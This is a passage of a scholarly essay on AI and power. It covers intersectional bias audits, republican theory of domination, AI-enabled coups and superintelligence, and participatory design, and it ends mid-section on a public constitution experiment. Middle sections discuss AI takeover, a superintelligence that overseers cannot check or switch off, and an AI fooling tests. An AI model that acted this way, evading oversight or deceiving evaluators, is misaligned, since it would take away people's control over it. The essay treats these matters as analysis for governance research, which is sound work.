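Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. Microsoft's figures fit this claim. The error rate for darker-skinned women is 20.8%, while the rates for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women add up to only 7.7%.

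When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the companies for *Actionable Auditing*, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. Public criticism seems to have been most effective at the companies it named.

Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from recognising who they are. More recently, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that police use to search a national database of photographs. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so an audit by race alone would have greatly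 overstated the risk to Black men and understated the risk to Black women.

The police could reduce these errors by requiring a closer match. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders had done so, then reversed the decision after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The bias therefore depended partly on how many innocent people the police were willing to suspect in return for more leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm in which independent testers had found no statistically significant bias. This finding is less reassuring if the smallest groups in the test had few people.

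### Language models that screen job applicants

Audits of hiring tools have produced less consistent results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) found that three résumé-matching models favored names associated with White people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five chatbot-style models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men, but Black men received lower scores. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

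In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found, by contrast, that models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men when given realistic details such as a description of the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

These results count against the claim that AI always reproduces the existing racial hierarchy. They support Crenshaw's narrower point, since an auditor who looked only at race or only at sex in An's study would have missed how the models treated Black men. Critical race scholars could add that changing the name on a résumé tests only part of the problem, because unequal schools and earlier discrimination also affect the rest of the résumé.

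Developers have since replaced most of these models, and an audit of one model is weak evidence about its successor. Employers would have to test the version they use, with their own instructions and job descriptions. They should not rely on a human reviewer to correct the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people advice from a simulated AI system as they chose between job applicants. When the advice was severely biased, participants followed it about 90% of the time.

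### When groups become too small to measure

An intersectional audit needs enough people in every combination of attributes. Suppose a benefits agency records two genders, six ethnic groups, five age bands and whether someone is disabled. That makes 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 120 groups. If the agency has 12,000 records spread evenly across them, each group has 100.

Now suppose 10% of the sampled cases in one group contain mistakes. The standard error, which measures how much such a figure typically varies by chance, is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 records per group, or 108,000 in all. Even if the agency treated all 120 groups the same, an auditor using the usual 5% test of significance would expect about six to look unusual.

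Real groups also differ in size. If half the claimants are women, 3% belong to a particular ethnic group, 10% are in the oldest age band and 15% are disabled, and these traits are unrelated, the 12,000 records will include about three people with all four.

American courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, which Crenshaw also discusses, a Black woman claimed that her employer discriminated in promotions. The judges would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. There were only two fewer Black women among supervisors than expected, and the court did not accept such a small shortfall as evidence of discrimination.

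One solution is to borrow information from other groups. Suppose an auditor finds errors in 20 of one group's 100 records, compared with 10% overall. If groups' true rates typically differ from the average by about three percentage points, and chance typically shifts the observed rate by about another three, a multilevel statistical model will estimate this group's rate at about 15%, halfway between 10% and 20%. This keeps the auditor from overreacting to a few unlucky cases. But if the agency does treat this group exceptionally badly, the model will partly hide the pattern that Crenshaw wanted courts to see.

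*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) proposes a method that searches a very large number of overlapping groups for unfair treatment. The method weights each gap by the size of the group, so a 20-point gap in 1% of the population counts the same as a one-point gap in 20% of it. This weighting keeps the search reliable but gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Auditors can avoid some of these compromises by collecting different evidence. *Gender Shades* deliberately included enough faces of each type. Researchers who test a hiring model can invent as many résumés as they like. Interviews and case files help when the group is tiny, because one woman's file may prove that an official applied an unlawful rule to her. Her file cannot show how common this was, but it may help the auditor decide which records to check next.

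### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics most often complain that intersectionality has no natural stopping point. Anyone can divide Black women further by age, religion or disability until each group contains one person. Jennifer Nash, a sympathetic critic, argued in *Re-thinking Intersectionality* (2008) that the concept was vague and lacked a clear method. In response to such worries, Collins argues that some hierarchies matter more than others in a given setting, so an investigator can start with racism alone and add others as needed. At GM there was a specific reason to look at Black women, because the company had hired almost none before 1970 and then laid people off by date of hire.

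A related objection is that almost any injustice involves an institution, a rule, an idea and a personal encounter, so it is hard to imagine a case that would fall outside the four domains and prove Collins wrong. Defenders can fairly reply that a checklist can be useful without being falsifiable. A doctor can use a list of questions to remember to ask about a patient's job, even though the list isn't a theory of disease. But this defense fails if someone presents the completed checklist as an explanation.

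Some critics on the left think this approach sets too low a standard. The political scientist Adolph Reed argues that people who focus on racial disparities could accept a society in which 1% of the population owned nearly everything, provided the 1% had the right racial mix. This is a good objection to many fairness audits but a weaker one against Collins, who includes class among the hierarchies and would still object to so few people owning so much.

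Others suspect that the theory puts the views of oppressed people beyond criticism. The law professor Randall Kennedy argued in *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia* (1989) that readers should judge scholarship on its merits, not by its author's race. But Collins rejects the idea that the most oppressed group sees most clearly. She holds that every group has only a partial view, and that the ideas many groups independently accept come closest to objective truth. This position is more modest than her critics often suppose, though it leaves open what to do when the groups disagree.

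The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped uncover the bias in the health algorithm, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Developers can change a formula quickly. A critical race scholar would answer that someone still has to want to change it, as the British police's decision about matching thresholds illustrates.

### Who would lose most in a seizure of power?

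Using Collins's approach to study an AI-enabled coup means paying attention to people whom the state already treats badly. The state has files on them, its officials are used to distrusting them, and other citizens may not object if they are targeted. Collins uses the four domains to describe efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 American presidential election. These included legal action to declare voters ineligible (structural), moving a polling place into a sheriff's office (disciplinary), false stories about voter fraud (cultural, her later name for hegemonic) and encouraging White citizens to patrol the polls (interpersonal). Someone planning to seize power with AI could automate much of this, and might begin with voters whose exclusion had drawn little protest before.

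Historical evidence only partly supports this prediction. In 1933 the Nazis' first concentration camps held mainly communists and other political opponents, because these were the people best able to resist. But within ten weeks of taking office, the government also passed a law to remove Jews from the civil service, with some exceptions. A new ruler may first target whoever most threatens him, whatever their place in the existing hierarchy.

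The theory also raises the question of whose losses count as a catastrophe. In Alabama in 1950, officials kept most Black adults from voting, though many people called the United States a democracy. If a coup is catastrophic because people lose political power, these citizens were already living with much of that catastrophe. Similarly, the experts who rated AI risks used a scale on which a million deaths counted as catastrophic. A harm that ruined the lives of everyone in a group of 50,000 might not reach that level.

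Such groups could still lose a lot in a coup. Collins credits lawsuits and new laws with real gains for Black women and expects more. A dictator could close the courts to everyone, but people with no other way to defend themselves would lose the most.

An AI takeover is harder to fit into the matrix. Collins describes hierarchies among human groups, each with a long history and people who benefit from it. AI systems that seized power for themselves would belong to no race, class or gender, and every human group could end up beneath them. Even if "AI over humans" were added as another hierarchy, Collins's work on racism or class would offer little guidance on what goals such systems would have, how they would gain power or whether they can hold power at all. Her work is more useful for predicting the order in which people would suffer. If AI systems bought up land and electricity, for instance,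 people who already struggled to pay their bills would be the first to go without.

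## Republican theory: power that nobody can check

While Crenshaw and Collins mostly describe harms that have already happened, philosophers in the republican tradition think that power can wrong people even if nobody ever uses it against them. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may never be beaten or even given an order, but he is unfree because his master could start interfering at any time and he could do nothing about it.

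Republican theory comes from a political tradition, unrelated to the American party, that runs from ancient Rome through Renaissance Italy to seventeenth-century England and the American Revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans thought that free people have no master, not "even a benevolent and protective despot". The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to turn this idea into a modern theory.

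### Pettit's three conditions

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination from 1997, which has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it:

- has the capacity to interfere with the other;
- can do so on an arbitrary basis;
- can do so in at least some choices that the other would otherwise be able to make.

Interference means more or less deliberately making someone's choices worse. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misleading someone about it. For example, a landlord could interfere with tenants by changing the locks, raising the rent of anyone who complains, or falsely telling them that complaining is illegal. Accidents don't count as interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes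 someone else's favourite seat on the train.

Pettit first called power arbitrary when its holder could use it as he pleased, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people it affected. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", which made the test whether those people control the power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives an example. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask. When she makes you wait, she interferes with your choice, but on terms you set, so she does not dominate you. If she had kept the key on her own initiative, she would dominate you, even if she did it for your health.

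States constantly interfere in people's lives by taxing and punishing them. Pettit thinks a state can do this without dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally. Elections and legislatures provide some of that control, but that control ultimately depends on citizens' readiness to resist through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in extreme cases, revolution.

Pettit proposes the eyeball test to judge how much protection people need from one another. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, leaving aside anyone unusually timid. A tenant who laughs at her landlord's jokes because her lease is up for renewal does not have enough protection. Pettit adds a "tough-luck" test for dealings with the state. Someone who loses out from a government decision should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than a hostile will.

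The eyeball test is less reliable when power is hidden. A man who doesn't know that his bank's software has marked him as a bad risk may comfortably look the manager in the eye.

### A kind ruler and a difficult neighbour

Pettit contrasts his theory with two others. Thomas Hobbes thought people are unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought freedom requires every option to be open, including the ones we don't want to take. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close those options at will.

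An example with invented figures illustrates the difference between non-interference and non-domination. A kind ruler has a 0.1% chance each year of interfering in your life, and nobody can stop him. Your neighbour has a 5% chance, but she answers to the courts.

| | Kind ruler | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of interfering in any one year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of interfering at least once in 20 years | 2% | 64% |
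| Who can stop the interference or order compensation | Nobody | A court |

If freedom means a low risk of interference, the neighbour is a greater threat than the ruler, provided both would do equal damage. But rulers can usually do more damage. If the neighbour's interference would cost you £1,000 and the ruler's would cost you £50,000, your expected loss from each is £50 a year.

Pettit thinks the ruler dominates you whatever the figures are, and the neighbour does not, provided that the courts work. The 0.1% risk depends on the ruler's mood. It could be 50% next week if you offend him, or you might get it down to 0.05% by flattering him. If we measured freedom by the risk of interference, we would have to say that flattery had made you freer, which Pettit finds absurd. He seems right that something is wrong when people have to live like this, though they might lack equality rather than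 freedom.

People also have to be able to use the courts in practice. If suing the neighbour would cost you £20,000, she can do £1,000 of damage every year with little fear of being taken to court.

### Lenders, platforms and the tax office

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies the theory to the people who build and deploy AI. In one example, a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. Applicants depend on the bank and its developers for something they need, which gives both power over them. Because the software learns from data and is hard to interpret, it may be unclear who is responsible for a refusal or how an applicant could contest it. Maas concludes that such systems create a potential for domination, though the degree varies. Someone who needs a home and has only one bank to ask is in a much worse position than someone who wants spare cash and could try five others.

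Banks had this sort of power long before they had software, and a human loan officer can also withhold his reasons. Software makes a bigger difference when many lenders use the same model, because other banks are then no real alternative. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman examine this problem in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They call a decision arbitrary, roughly, when it lacks good reasons, which is different from Pettit's idea of uncontrolled power. They argue that a single arbitrary decision is not usually a serious wrong, but that it becomes one when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities.

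Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given reliable applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, it is one in ten, because each lender makes the same number of mistakes but they all make them about the same people. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that the mistakes vary. An applicant refused by one lender might then be accepted by another, but would still have no control over any of the lenders.

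Hamilton thinks that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people. He describes a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser because he fears targeted ads will spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who adapts to his master. This example is weak because the advertiser, like a passenger who takes someone's favourite seat, isn't trying to make anyone's choices worse. Hamilton's political cases are stronger. Before an important Turkish election, Elon Musk agreed to demands from the country's leaders to censor some posts on X, and the people affected had no authority over his decision.

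Users can leave a platform, but Hamilton points out that they can lose a lot by doing so and would still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. He gives companies some credit for features such as the "Not Interested" button, which lets people reject certain kinds of content. But a company could remove the button in its next update, so by Pettit's standard it is closer to a favour than a means of control.

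Hamilton also says that platforms dominate their users whether or not the algorithms radicalise anyone, because the companies could influence people if they chose. But a company that couldn't change its users' minds would not have this power, so republicans still need evidence about platforms' effects on users.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority could stop a family's payments without explaining why. To the extent that parents could not contest such decisions, the authority dominated all of them, including those who were always paid on time. Parents could go to court, but this helped them little because for years the courts accepted the harsh repayment rule. Parents whom officials had called fraudsters, and whose letters they ignored, could hardly have attributed their treatment to bad luck.

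The theory does less to explain why families of foreign descent fared worst, since the authority had the same legal powers over everyone. A republican could point out that a parent who speaks little Dutch and has no lawyer is less able to contest a decision. That explains part of the inequality, but not why the developers made citizenship a risk factor.

### Can software reduce officials' power?

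*Rule by Automation* (2022), by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, argues that replacing officials with algorithms could make people freer. Hamilton summarises the paper's three reasons. First, algorithms have no will of their own, so they cannot be anybody's master. Second, they leave officials less discretion in applying the law. Third, their decisions don't depend on whether an official is hungry, proud or in a bad mood.

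Sparks and Jayaram's strongest point is about discretion. Software's lack of a will matters less, because the people who commission and design it have wills. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and say that automation reduces domination only under certain conditions, including that citizens can contest automated decisions and have equal influence over the officials who use the software.

Suppose an agency replaces 200 caseworkers, who each decide 500 claims, with software that one team designs. The 100,000 claimants no longer have to please a caseworker, but that team now has power over them all. A parliament or court can supervise one team more easily than 200 caseworkers, so the claimants may end up freer. If nobody supervises the team, the claimants have a single master with more power than any caseworker had. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in this way because the government ignored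 the early rulings against it.

### Would a friendly superintelligence be our master?

Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, hope that developers can make it friendly. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a bad outcome even if they treated us well. Luck sets out the argument roughly as follows:

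1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices and we could not control it.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only for our own good. It also wouldn't be enough for the AI to ask what we want and then do it. Citizens control a government because they could ultimately overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence.

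Sparrow accepts that we would stay free if the AI could not act against our interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into it. Pettit's work helps show what those limits would require. Simpson reports that Pettit doesn't consider good intentions a real check, because people can change their minds, but thinks an inner obstacle can be one if it is disabling, as a phobia is. An AI system that merely prefers not to harm us is like the kind master, whereas one that cannot consider harming us is more like someone physically unable to step into a lift. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems closer to giving it a preference. Even if developers could give an AI something like a phobia, they might also be able to remove it, in which case the rest of us would depend on them.

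Luck replies by comparing a friendly superintelligence with God, understood as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. We could not overthrow God or meet God as equals, and God could interfere in any choice we make. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, and suggests giving up the first premise and instead wanting "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while still allowing interference when it is right.

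To support this, Luck imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If their AI cannot act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks a future in which the AI can act against their interests and stops them is clearly better, even though that AI dominates humanity.

The comparison with God has limits. God is good by definition, while developers would have to test whether an AI system was good, and a very intelligent one might fool the tests. We can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, whereas we have no say in whether God exists. A determined republican could accept the conclusion about God, as the journalist Christopher Hitchens did when he complained of a celestial dictatorship.

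The example of the aliens shows that humanity might need something to restrain it. Republicans can agree, because the humans in the example are about to dominate everyone else. But the example does not show that whatever restrains them should be unchecked, because the aliens would have no more control over the AI than the humans would.

Luck shows that domination is not always a decisive objection to a friendly superintelligence. If one were the only thing that could prevent human extinction, most people would probably accept it as a master. But Sparrow's main point still holds, because losing control would be a drawback however kind the AI was. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

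*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why the usual republican remedies might fail against a superintelligence. A legislature can change a central bank's mandate if it dislikes the results. But a superintelligence would dominate people because of the gap in ability between them, which no new committee could close. An off switch would also be of little use if people could not tell when to press it.

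Rost adds that several safeguards could fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee, and politicians can replace its governors. But people who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning will also struggle to judge its performance or contest its decisions. This conclusion depends on a very large gap between the system's reasoning and what people can understand. Overseers might narrow the gap by using other AI systems, but they would then need some way to check those systems.

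On Pettit's republican view, we would lose our freedom once AI systems could overrule us and we could not stop them, even if they had not yet used that power. This could happen before anyone noticed a takeover. Bales counts incapacitation and disenfranchisement as forms of disempowerment too, but concentrates on cases where AI systems actually use their power over people.

### Promises and fines

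AI companies often promise to limit themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a pause might achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. But Anthropic could make the change without anyone else's permission, whether or not it was wise.

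On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

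A promise that its maker can freely withdraw is not a check by Pettit's standard, and neither is a kind master's resolution to stay kind. But a company that withdraws a promise might lose customers and staff, and journalists could quote the promise when they criticize the company. If the company writes the promise into its contracts, customers can sue when it breaks the promise. An outside auditor can also help if the company cannot dismiss the auditor or suppress the findings. A promise comes closer to being a check the more the company would lose by breaking it and the less control the company has over that loss.

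The European Union has a stronger kind of check. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, for breaking their duties under the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission's own power is checked too, because companies can challenge its fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

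Even an enforceable rule can be weak. A company that earns €2 billion by breaking a rule still profits after a €600 million fine. The EU can also change its rules, as it did when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but it has to pass a new law to do so, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy. Ordinary Europeans have only distant control over the Commission, and people elsewhere have none, even if they use the same models.

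### Could some coalition always dominate everyone?

Enough people acting together could overpower almost anybody. The philosopher Matthew Kramer used this point against Pettit, arguing that a society can make such attacks very unlikely but cannot make them impossible. Simpson develops it into an argument that republican freedom is impossible.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them can interfere with him by acting together, but none can do so alone. If one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on both of them to keep refusing, so they dominate him. Simpson then supposes that all three are kind. The slave is safer, because two masters would have to change their minds before they could interfere, but he still does as he likes only because they let him.

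Simpson's real-life example is a young Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Everyone in his village has come to reject the caste system, and he no longer thinks about being attacked. But only the villagers' convictions stop them from joining forces against him, and Pettit says convictions are not a check. Anyone who lives among other people is in the same position, including kings and presidents. The state cannot solve the problem either, because citizens strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to overpower any one person. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue.

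*Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018), by Pettit and Frank Lovett, makes the obvious reply that only an agent can dominate, and people who have not organised are not yet an agent. Simpson discusses a test by the philosopher Niko Kolodny that makes this reply more exact. Under the test, one person dominates another only if he would succeed in interfering while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. A lone villager who wanted to attack the Dalit would fail, so he does not dominate the Dalit. Laws and customs can also make it harder for people to organise into a group that could dominate.

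This reply keeps republican freedom possible, but it has an awkward consequence. If the three kind masters agree to act together whenever two of them wish, they form an agent that dominates the slave, even though they are as kind as before. Pettit can accept this, because organisation gives people abilities they did not have separately. Kramer could answer that the slave should care instead about how likely the masters are to turn on him.

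AI could make Pettit's reply much less reassuring. If one master acquires ten armed robots that obey only her, she no longer needs a partner. By Kolodny's test, she dominates the slave however kind the other masters are, unless they can stop the robots. Similarly, a president whose AI-controlled army obeys only him dominates the citizens even before he gives an order. The constitution may be unchanged, but it depended on people being able to resist. Investigators can therefore say that something has gone wrong before any coup takes place.

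Kramer's approach leads to a similar warning. Suppose ten people could take part in a coup, and each independently has a 5% chance of being willing. If a coup takes three of them, the chance that enough are willing is about 1%. If AI lets any one of them do it alone, the chance rises to about 40%. So Pettit and Kramer would both have reason to make a coup require the cooperation of as many people as possible, for instance by ensuring that no one person can command all of a country's military AI.

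### One value or three?

Lazar shares many of Pettit's worries about unchecked power but does not adopt his ideal of freedom. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to eliminate every possibility of domination. He also thinks that "non-domination" runs together several concerns that explain more when we keep them apart:

- **Individual liberty** is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it.
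- **Relational equality** means that people treat one another as moral equals and that their institutions support this.
- **Collective self-determination** means that people together have the power to shape the terms on which they live.

This explains the case of the kind ruler rather well. He poses only a small risk to your liberty, less than the neighbour does, but he stands above you and you have no say in how he rules. The neighbour is your equal before the law and does not govern you. It also shows why different remedies address different problems. A company that reliably keeps its promises to users reduces the risk to their liberty but gives them no say in its rules.

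Eliminating domination may be undesirable. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that we could not completely remove parents' unchecked power over their children without sacrificing care and intimacy. Similarly, to make it impossible for any group to misuse AI, a government might have to monitor every powerful computer, which would give the government itself a dangerous amount of power.

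A republican could reply that the three values often suffer together because power that the people subject to it cannot control threatens all three. Pettit's idea may not need to be an idea of freedom. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) sets aside the link with freedom and compares domination directly with subordination. Someone who thinks the kind ruler's subjects are free can still object to their having a master.

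## Asking how AI shifts power: design justice and participation

Republican theorists ask who can check power that someone already holds, but the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri wanted AI researchers to think about power earlier, while they are still deciding what to build. In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Don't Ask if Artificial Intelligence Is Good or Fair, Ask How It Shifts Power*, she argued that "good" and "fair" are so broad that they can describe almost any system. She thought researchers mostly supply accurate information to decision-makers and do little for the people their data describe. In her view, those people need ways to investigate, contest, influence and even dismantle AI.

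Suppose a firm predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent and sells the predictions to landlords. It could use similar methods to predict which landlords will neglect repairs, and sell those predictions to tenants. Both products might be 90% accurate, and equally accurate for every ethnic group. An audit of accuracy and fairness would rate them the same, although the first gives landlords more power over tenants and the second gives tenants some protection against landlords.

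The answer to Kalluri's question depends on what the AI system is compared with. The Dutch tax authority's risk model made things worse for parents without Dutch citizenship than checking applications at random would have. But a model with no citizenship question might have been an improvement on the officials who picked out an "Antillean nest" by hand. Anyone who says that a system shifts power should therefore say what would have happened without it.

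### Design justice

Design justice is a movement of designers, researchers and community organisers who try to act on this kind of question. The Design Justice Network starts from the observation that the people most harmed by design decisions usually have the least influence over them. Its members promise to follow ten principles, last updated in 2018. These include centring the voices of those people, caring more about a design's effects than about the designer's intentions, treating the designer as a facilitator instead of an expert, and looking for what already works in a community before designing anything new. A benefits agency that did this might find that most mistakes come from one confusing form, and rewrite it instead of buying software.

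Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) gives the example of airport body scanners. The operator presses a button for "male" or "female", and the machine flags any body that doesn't match the expected shape. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, can expect a search whichever button the operator presses, though nobody intended this. The Berkman Klein Center's *Designing AI Justice* (2019) quotes Costanza-Chock as saying that design justice "goes beyond fairness" because designers must also think about Collins's matrix of domination.

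Lee, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, writing on behalf of the Design Justice Network's steering committee, ask who is harmed and who takes part. Supporters of design justice also want people to act together, an ability theorists call "power with". The management thinker Mary Parker Follett contrasted it with "power over" in the 1920s, and Hannah Arendt later defined power itself as the ability to act in concert. A similar term, "collective power", appears in the network's mission statement in Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network*.

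The Dutch parents had very little "power with" while each family dealt with the tax authority alone. From 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented a group of parents who had used the same childminding agency and had all lost their benefits, so she could compare their files. A group can also share legal costs, so 200 parents can cover a €20,000 bill by paying €100 each. "Power with" can also do harm, as when landlords share a blacklist of tenants.

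### Consultation and control

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, thought officials used the word "participation" for very different things. Her *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight of them by how much power citizens get. The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

| Rung | What happens | With a benefits agency's fraud software |
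|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support | Parents sign a statement praising the software |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the citizens as the problem | Parents who complain must attend a budgeting course |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | Parents get a leaflet about the software |
| 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions | Parents fill in a survey |
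| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, officials decide | Two parents join a twelve-member advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under agreed rules | The agency can't change the software without a parents' group |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have the dominant say | Parents hold most of the seats on the board that approves the software |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A parents' organisation runs the checks itself |

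Arnstein called rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they like. Several of her examples come from Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and one is from New Haven, the city Dahl had studied. Officials there wrote a proposal, presented it to 300 residents, and asked for a show of hands on each part, such as a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. If the officials would have gone ahead regardless, the vote gave the residents no power by Dahl's definition either.

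The residents then demanded control. They formed a corporation that received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, hired its own planners, and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed the plan. The city council kept a final veto, so Arnstein classed this as delegated power. Of the first 75 Model Cities, only about 15 shared significant power, and in all but one of those, angry residents rather than the city had started the negotiations.

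Consultation can still improve a decision. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed lessons in avoiding expensive local shops. Residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. But people's answers depend on the options they know about. Poor mothers kept saying in surveys that they wanted playgrounds, and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

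### Four questions about the Dutch risk model

A design justice researcher might first ask who proposed the Dutch risk model. The tax authority introduced it when politicians were demanding tougher checks after reports that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the benefits system. Parents might have suggested something different, such as a phone call before payments stopped.

Ministers, parliament and the data protection authority all had some power to stop the model, but the authority published its report only in July 2020. A parent could at most contest the decision in her own case, which would have left the model running for everyone else.

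Families bore most of the cost of the errors, which affects how cautious an agency will be. Suppose an agency considers lowering the score at which it investigates. It would check another 1,050 families at €200 each, or €210,000. It would catch 50 more cheats and recover €8,000 from each, or €400,000. The agency would gain €190,000. But if the 1,000 honest families each lose €1,000 in overdraft charges and missed work while they wait, they lose €1 million in total. An agency that had to compensate them promptly would be €810,000 worse off and would not lower the score. Making the agency pay for its mistakes would therefore protect families even if none of them attended a meeting.

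The authority could switch the model off at any time, but parents could avoid it only by giving up the benefit. Switching it off would still have left the fraud labels in the files and the debts outstanding, so families also needed a way to correct the records. An arrangement on the partnership rung might have let a parents' group suspend the model whenever reviewers overturned more than, say, a fifth of the decisions it had led to.

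### What researchers value, and what participants may change

Kalluri's complaint that researchers mostly serve decision-makers has some support. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined which qualities were treated as desirable in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared in 96% of them, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Only 15% explained, even partly, how the work met a need in society, and two papers mentioned possible harm. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier papers to 55% in the later ones.

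Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define these values in ways that tend to centralise power. The counts alone don't prove this, since a more efficient algorithm could help a tenants' union as well as a bank. The authors were also writing for technical reviewers in limited space, and NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, did not ask for statements about wider impact until 2020. The growth in company authors is firmer evidence about who shapes the field.

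One might expect participatory projects to do better. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 of them and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. What participants could influence was mostly superficial:

- All 80 projects let them shape the user interface, for instance how the system explained its results.
- Eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose.
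- Eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or the score at which it acts.
- None let them rule out using AI.

Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the projects, and only three projects involved community members from start to finish. One researcher said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Researchers often wanted to involve people more but lacked time or money, or had managers with other priorities.

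The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project whose participants had persuaded the organisers not to use AI would probably have been left out. The figures for scope and for the model are harder to attribute to selection, because the criterion did not exclude projects in which participants had a say in either.

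### A constitution written by the public

One experiment gave members of the public a say in how a chatbot behaves. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use those judgements to adjust the chatbot. Before the experiment, Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles.

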